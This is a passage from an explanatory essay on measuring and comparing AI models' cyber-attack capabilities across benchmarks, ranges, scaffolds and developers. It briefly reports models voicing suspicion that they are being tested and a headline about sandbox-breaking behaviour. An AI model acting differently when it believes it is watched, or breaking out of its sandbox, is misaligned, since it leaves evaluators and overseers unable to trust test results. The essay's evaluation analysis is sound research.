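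Software that fits a formula like the Rosetta Stone's would still produce a difficulty estimate for the new range. Ho and colleagues include a penalty on extreme values, which keeps the estimate finite even if every model scores zero. In that case, the estimate comes from the penalty rather than the models' performance.

Evaluators can avoid this by introducing a new range before the old one is saturated and making it only moderately harder. Suppose the best current model finishes the old range 60% of the time. If its odds of success are four times lower on the new range, it will finish about 27% of the time, which is enough to link the two ranges. If its odds are 100 times lower, it will finish only 1.5% of the time, and ten attempts will probably all fail. Difficulty is hard to predict before testing, so evaluators may have to try early versions of a range on current models and adjust it.

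Milestone scores would let weaker models such as Opus 4.6 contribute, because the Rosetta Stone formula can use any score between 0% and 100%. However, the formula relies on scores rising smoothly with capability, and one hard step in a chain can keep the average score flat until models get past that step, after which the average jumps. Two ranges with hard steps in different places would have differently shaped curves, and a handful of models would be too few to show the difference.

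### Reusing part of a scenario

An evaluator could also build part of the old range into the new one, for example by copying eight steps with the same machines and vulnerabilities. If the copied steps come first, every agent attempts them, but the strongest models may all complete them, in which case the steps can't distinguish between those models. If they come late, only agents that complete the new earlier steps reach them. Those agents are a selected group, and they arrive with different information and fewer tokens left than agents had on the old range. The reading assessment had a similar problem with identical questions in different booklets.

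Starting separate attempts directly at the copied steps would solve this. Every model would receive the same credentials, notes and token budget, so the evaluator could compare old and new models fairly on that segment. The segment would also have to stay secret, and a defender on the new network would have to leave it alone. But a model that had become better at managing a long operation, which the full scenario was meant to detect, might show no improvement on a short segment if it hadn't become better at any single step.

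A fixed battery could connect the ranges too, if old and new models all took it. Suppose models that solve 65% of the battery finish the old range half the time, and models that solve 80% finish the new one half the time. The evaluator could infer that the new range is harder by 15 percentage points of battery score. The inference fails if newer models chain skills together better than older models with the same battery score. They would finish the new range more often than their battery scores predict, and the evaluator would underestimate its difficulty.

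Estimates of human completion time link the old and new ranges even less reliably. If AISI's estimate of 20 hours for "The Last Ones" is as uncertain as METR's estimates for its own tasks, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. Some of these errors can average out across a battery of dozens of tasks, but not in a single range. Unless some old models score between the floor and the ceiling on both ranges, plotting the new range as a separate series is safer.

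## Can results from different developers be compared?

Developers can test two current models in the same week, so comparing them doesn't involve worn-out tasks or withdrawn models. But each developer mostly tests its own models, on tests it has chosen. For cyber capabilities, Anthropic and OpenAI now both use at least two of the same public batteries, but their task sets, scaffolds and scoring rules may differ. An outside body that runs every model itself can make a much fairer comparison, whether it uses end-to-end scenarios or component batteries.

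### What the companies disclose about cyber

The leading companies' cyber tests hardly overlapped in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of their disclosures for that year's models, no named test appeared on more than one of the lists for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic listed two public batteries (CyberGym and Cybench), 23 private challenges made with Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines made with Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI listed capture-the-flag tasks and five cyber ranges of light to medium difficulty. Google DeepMind listed three sets of capture-the-flag tasks and a battery of eight challenges on key skills, but no range.

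By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported results on ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon's battery of 41 browser vulnerabilities, and on ExploitGym, a public battery of 898 tasks that require an agent to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and the blogger Simon Willison lists more of the company's figures. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* goes through the cyber results in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's own test of finding known vulnerabilities.

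The table combines these results with OpenAI's earlier ones for GPT-5.5. The Google DeepMind column describes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and may not reflect the company's current tests. A dash means the sources named above list no such test.

| Type of test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (battery) | Mythos 5.2: near the ceiling | Astra: 100%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5% | – |
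| ExploitGym (battery) | Mythos 5.2: 341 of 869 | Astra: 42.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% | – |
| Irregular's long scenarios | Mythos 5.2: substantial progress | GPT-5.5: 26% | – |
| Company's own battery | CVE Rediscovery, 1,829 items: Mythos 5.2, 89.6% | Capture-the-flag tasks | Capture-the-flag tasks |
| Company's own scenarios | – | 15 networks: GPT-5.5 passed 14 | – |

Only the first three rows allow any comparison between companies. On ExploitBench, both companies' best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. The Irregular scenarios would be useful if both companies had used the same version, but OpenAI's result is for a model from the spring and Anthropic's is for one from November. On ExploitGym, the difference is small and the two results cover different numbers of tasks.

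If each model made one attempt per task, Astra's 42.4% fits 381 tasks solved out of 898 but can't be a score out of 869, because 368 solved tasks would round to 42.3% and 369 to 42.5%. Anthropic may therefore have left out 29 tasks when it tested Mythos 5.2, perhaps because they were faulty. On the full set, Mythos 5.2 would have scored between 38.0%, if it had solved none of those tasks, and 41.2%, if it had solved them all. Astra would still lead by one to four percentage points, but a larger token budget or a better scaffold could easily produce a lead of that size.

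The in-house tests are better suited to tracking one company's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 compares it with Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also summarises its cyber results by comparing it with the company's own models. But a company can choose which of its tests to emphasise. Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery, but according to a footnote mentioned in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the two models performed about equally on Anthropic's other evaluations. The vulnerabilities in CVE Rediscovery were already public, so a newer model may also have read about more of them.

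The Future of Life Institute found that all three companies gave some account of their test environment, benchmarks and comparison baselines. This is a fairly low standard, because a card can describe the operating system and tools without giving the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the sources they checked left out the token budget.

### Why a shared name is not enough

The gap between two developers' models on ExploitBench depends on which score is compared. The benchmark awards up to 16 points per vulnerability, and a model reaches the top tier only if it can run arbitrary code on the target. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that in the first results, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, both with occasional hints from a person. Mythos Preview's average was almost twice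 GPT-5.5's, but it reached the top tier about ten times as often, on 21 vulnerabilities compared with two.

OpenAI's figure of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably a share of points, since it doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 41 tasks or 123 attempts. It is 27 percentage points higher than Mythos Preview's 51% (21 out of 41 tasks), but less than 17 percentage points higher than Mythos Preview's share of points, 62%.

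CyberGym has a similar problem. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a website that collects its published scores, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all 1,507 tasks, while the benchmark's makers used a subset of 300 for their own results.

The scaffold can matter even more, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning benchmark, unrelated to hacking, in which an agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports results with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

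| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both scaffolds use the same setting, the gap is 45 points at high effort and 80 at low effort. Effort made a large difference in the standard scaffold and almost none in the other. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so Astra didn't gain its advantage by spending more.

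Many readers saw a comparison that mixed the two scaffolds. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the standard scaffold. The Next Web had itself published the mismatched figures. When both models use the standard scaffold, their scores differ by 55 percentage points instead of 92.

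55 may not be the right answer either. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that the standard scaffold had held Sol back, and that retaining its reasoning and condensing its context tripled its scores. If the 7.8% also tripled, Sol would score about 23% with OpenAI's settings, and Astra would be 77 points ahead. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's claim that these settings matter.

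In ARC Prize's view, the standard scaffold compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows how well a model works with the features its developer designed for it. The second deserves serious attention when measuring dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who pays for a model can use those features too. A standard scaffold that discards a model's reasoning could make the model look safer than it is.

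The ARC result doesn't show that cyber scores vary as much with the scaffold, and METR found much smaller scaffold effects on software tasks. But cyber ranges may be closer to ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because an agent spending up to 100 million tokens also depends on what it retains from earlier work. Range scores from different scaffolds should therefore be compared with particular caution.

### One outside body testing everyone

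AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models avoids most of these problems because AISI ran all the models itself. On 70 tasks from its battery, with five attempts each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This was true at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

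The gap was wider on "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had been released less than seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025.

That headline fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber even when it came out. By AISI's method, V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on that range.

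The range result is another reason to doubt that models with equal scores on separate tasks are equally able to carry out an attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the battery but stopped making progress earlier on the range, although the record of steps doesn't show why. AISI gives the range result less weight than the battery result, but it reports broadly similar results on its other ranges.

A lag in months is also a coarse measure. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so GLM-5.2's lag is four or seven months depending on which of them it is matched to. A lag doesn't show how far ahead the frontier is now, either. By June, when GLM-5.2 came out, Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps on the range, twice as many as GLM-5.2. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump.

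AISI matched the models by tokens, and matching them by cost would give a different comparison. A run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Among tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI used other providers for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ. Matching by tokens seems better for comparing what models can do, but matching by cost is more useful for judging what a criminal could afford.

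### What still differs under one tester

A single tester can fix the tasks and the scoring, but it depends on each developer for access to closed models.

The version a tester receives may not be the one that customers get. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that Anthropic gave its partners the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, which did better on AISI's ranges. AISI's first results, from an older checkpoint, may therefore have understated what those partners had. According to Zvi, the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was, by contrast, stronger at AI research than the released model. If one developer supplies an early checkpoint and another supplies a finished product, differences in their results may partly reflect the stage of development.

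Safeguards can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, Anthropic returns an answer from the older Opus 4.8, so a tester using the public product would measure a mixture of two models.

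Safeguards that send blocked tasks to a fallback model can also distort a trend. Suppose a model solves 60% of a battery's tasks and its fallback solves 30%. If the safeguards block half of the tasks, the product scores 45%. If the next version blocks only a fifth, it scores 54%, even though neither the model nor its fallback has improved. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so the effect could be substantial. To compare capability, the tester needs every model with its safeguards off, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5 in its own comparison on CVE Rediscovery.

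Open-weight models refuse some requests too. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, so AISI retried them a few times. Retrying is reasonable if the aim is to measure ability, but it gives some models extra attempts.

Access time and elicitation are harder to equalise. An evaluator can work with an open-weight model for as long as it likes but may have only a short period with a closed model before release. With more time, it can fix more problems in the setup, run more attempts, and tune for each model. AISI did not tune for each model in its July comparison. A developer may also help outside testers with its own model. Anthropic worked with the makers of ExploitBench and ExploitGym to test Mythos Preview, which may have improved elicitation.

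Models may also differ in how they behave when they suspect a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Testers would not remove such differences between models by giving them all identical instructions.

### An open range that anyone can run

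Outsiders can't repeat AISI's comparison because its ranges are private. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, provides networks, tasks and evaluation software that anyone can download. It has two sets of tests. One contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The other, which is closer to an end-to-end scenario, has eight company-like networks with 156 machines, of which 43 are on an attack path and 113 are decoys. The agent starts with only the address of an entry point and tries to take over as many machines as it can. Some networks have antivirus software or a simulated defender.

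Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, three times each. They limited agents to 150 steps on each web application, 500 steps on each network, and two hours in either case. The table shows the network results for agents given no hints.

| Model | First attempt | Average of three | Solved in any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
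| Qwen-3.7-Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first on every measure. Qwen-3.7-Max ranked second by first-attempt score, and Opus 4.7 ranked second by average score. If each developer reported a different score, the models below first place could appear in almost any order.

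On the web applications, GPT-5.5 had the highest average, finding 16.1% of the vulnerabilities per run, but many of its finds differed between runs. Over three runs it found 31 different vulnerabilities, 17 of them in at least two runs. Its average implies 53 finds in total, counting repeats, so it found five of the 31 in all three runs, 12 in two, and 14 in just one. Liu and colleagues saw large differences between runs for every model.

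The comparison was also uneven in some ways, despite the "matched prompts and budgets". GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had to use Claude Code because they had no scaffold of their own. The results therefore reflect the scaffolds as well as the models. The models also used different amounts of text for equal numbers of steps. On the networks, Opus 4.7 averaged about 40 million tokens (if that is the unit of the paper's cost column) and GLM-5.1 about 18 million. GLM-5.1's runs averaged 111 minutes, close to the two-hour limit, so slow hosting may have cut some of them short.

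Refusals particularly affected Opus 4.7, which stopped 12 trials for safety reasons. Liu and colleagues left those trials out of its score. Each model had 24 trials without hints, three on each of eight networks, so the exclusion could cover up to half of them. If it did cover half, counting refusals as failures would roughly halve Opus 4.7's average. Leaving refusals out is better for estimating ability, but the remaining trials may not be typical, because a model may refuse more often on some networks than on others.

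Liu and colleagues hope their benchmark will provide a foundation for tracking capabilities over time. Parts of the design suit that purpose. The software resets each network between runs and checks for evidence that the agent controlled a machine. It runs scaffolds in containers, so an evaluator could preserve this year's version of Codex and use it again next year. Scores also have room to rise, since GPT-5.5 reached only 46.3% on the networks even with detailed hints.

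Using eight ranges also reduces the standard error. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, in which each run succeeds or fails, two ranges with ten runs each give a standard error of 23 percentage points. Eight ranges with three runs each give about 13, with only four more runs in total. An error of that size is still too large to detect modest progress, and the paper tests its six systems only once, so it doesn't yet contain a trend.

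The main weakness of an open range is that any developer can train a model on its networks. If next year's model doubles its score, an outsider can repeat the test and confirm the score but can't tell how much of the gain came from such training. The 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the web set will also become better known over time. An open range is therefore good for checking an evaluator's methods and for comparing models released before it. For later models, evaluators could keep a private range in reserve and use it to check whether one company's models had improved suspiciously fast on the open one.

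### Reporting standards and joint tests

Current reporting guidance covers only part of the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring every model the same way, but its guidance formally excludes agents, so it doesn't apply to cyber ranges or most cyber batteries. The kind of documentation that *Eval Factsheets* proposes would reveal differences between two developers' protocols but wouldn't remove them.

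ARC Prize has adopted a more concrete rule for its own benchmark. It now publishes results from both kinds of scaffold, labels each one and makes its testing software public. The same approach would work for cyber. A developer could report one run in a shared scaffold and another in its own best setup, and state the token budget, number of attempts, task list and treatment of refusals for each. Readers could then use the shared-scaffold results to compare developers and the best-setup results to judge risk.

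Joint tests make results more comparable because the institutes control the conditions, as the British and American institutes largely did in their assessment of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", well below the leading American models but close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had reached. If the conditions were the same, this would suggest a lag of around five months.

As a useful next step, two institutes could separately run the same models on copies of the same range. If their results differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would show how much the results depend on the tester. METR did something similar within one organisation when it compared its old and new platforms.

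### Tester or design?

Outside teams have run both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on several tests, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of tester and test design.

| Test | Design | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert tasks | Battery | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | Range | 22 steps | about 22 steps |
| ExploitGym | Battery | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |
| ExploitBench, without human hints | Battery with partial credit | 9.55 of 16 points | 4.30 of 16 points |

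AISI found GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview almost equal on both its battery and its range. The gap between them varied more across batteries that different teams ran, from a slight lead for GPT-5.5 on one to more than twice as many points for Mythos Preview on another.

Part of that may be due to who ran the tests. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex on ExploitBench, whereas AISI uses its own setup and had access to a GPT-5.5 checkpoint that refused fewer cyber requests. The ExploitBench runs also differed in cost, at about $36,400 for Mythos Preview and $3,100 for GPT-5.5 for almost the same number of attempts, according to The Decoder. The tests also differ in content. ExploitBench covers a single piece of browser software, and Mythos Preview may be much better at that kind of work. Nobody can separate these explanations until one team runs both models on all four tests.

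For comparing developers, having a single tester seems more important than whether the test is a battery or a range. Two companies' own scores on the same range can differ because they used different scaffolds or refusal rules, or because one left out a group of tasks, and readers can't correct for that. A single tester removes many of these differences, even with an ordinary battery. But a narrow battery is still unrepresentative when one tester runs it, so a ranking deserves more confidence when the same tester gets it from several batteries and ranges.
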